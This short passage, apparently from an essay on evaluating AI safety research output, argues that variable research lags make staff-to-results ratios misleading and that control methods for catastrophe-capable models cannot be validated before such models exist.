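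The delay between research and its results varies from project to project, so an analyst can't simply divide each year's results by the staff of one earlier year. For some of the most important safety work, the delay depends on capabilities research. No one can confirm that a method for controlling a model capable of causing a catastrophe works until such a model exists. By then, funders and companies will have made the decisions that the weights were supposed to inform.
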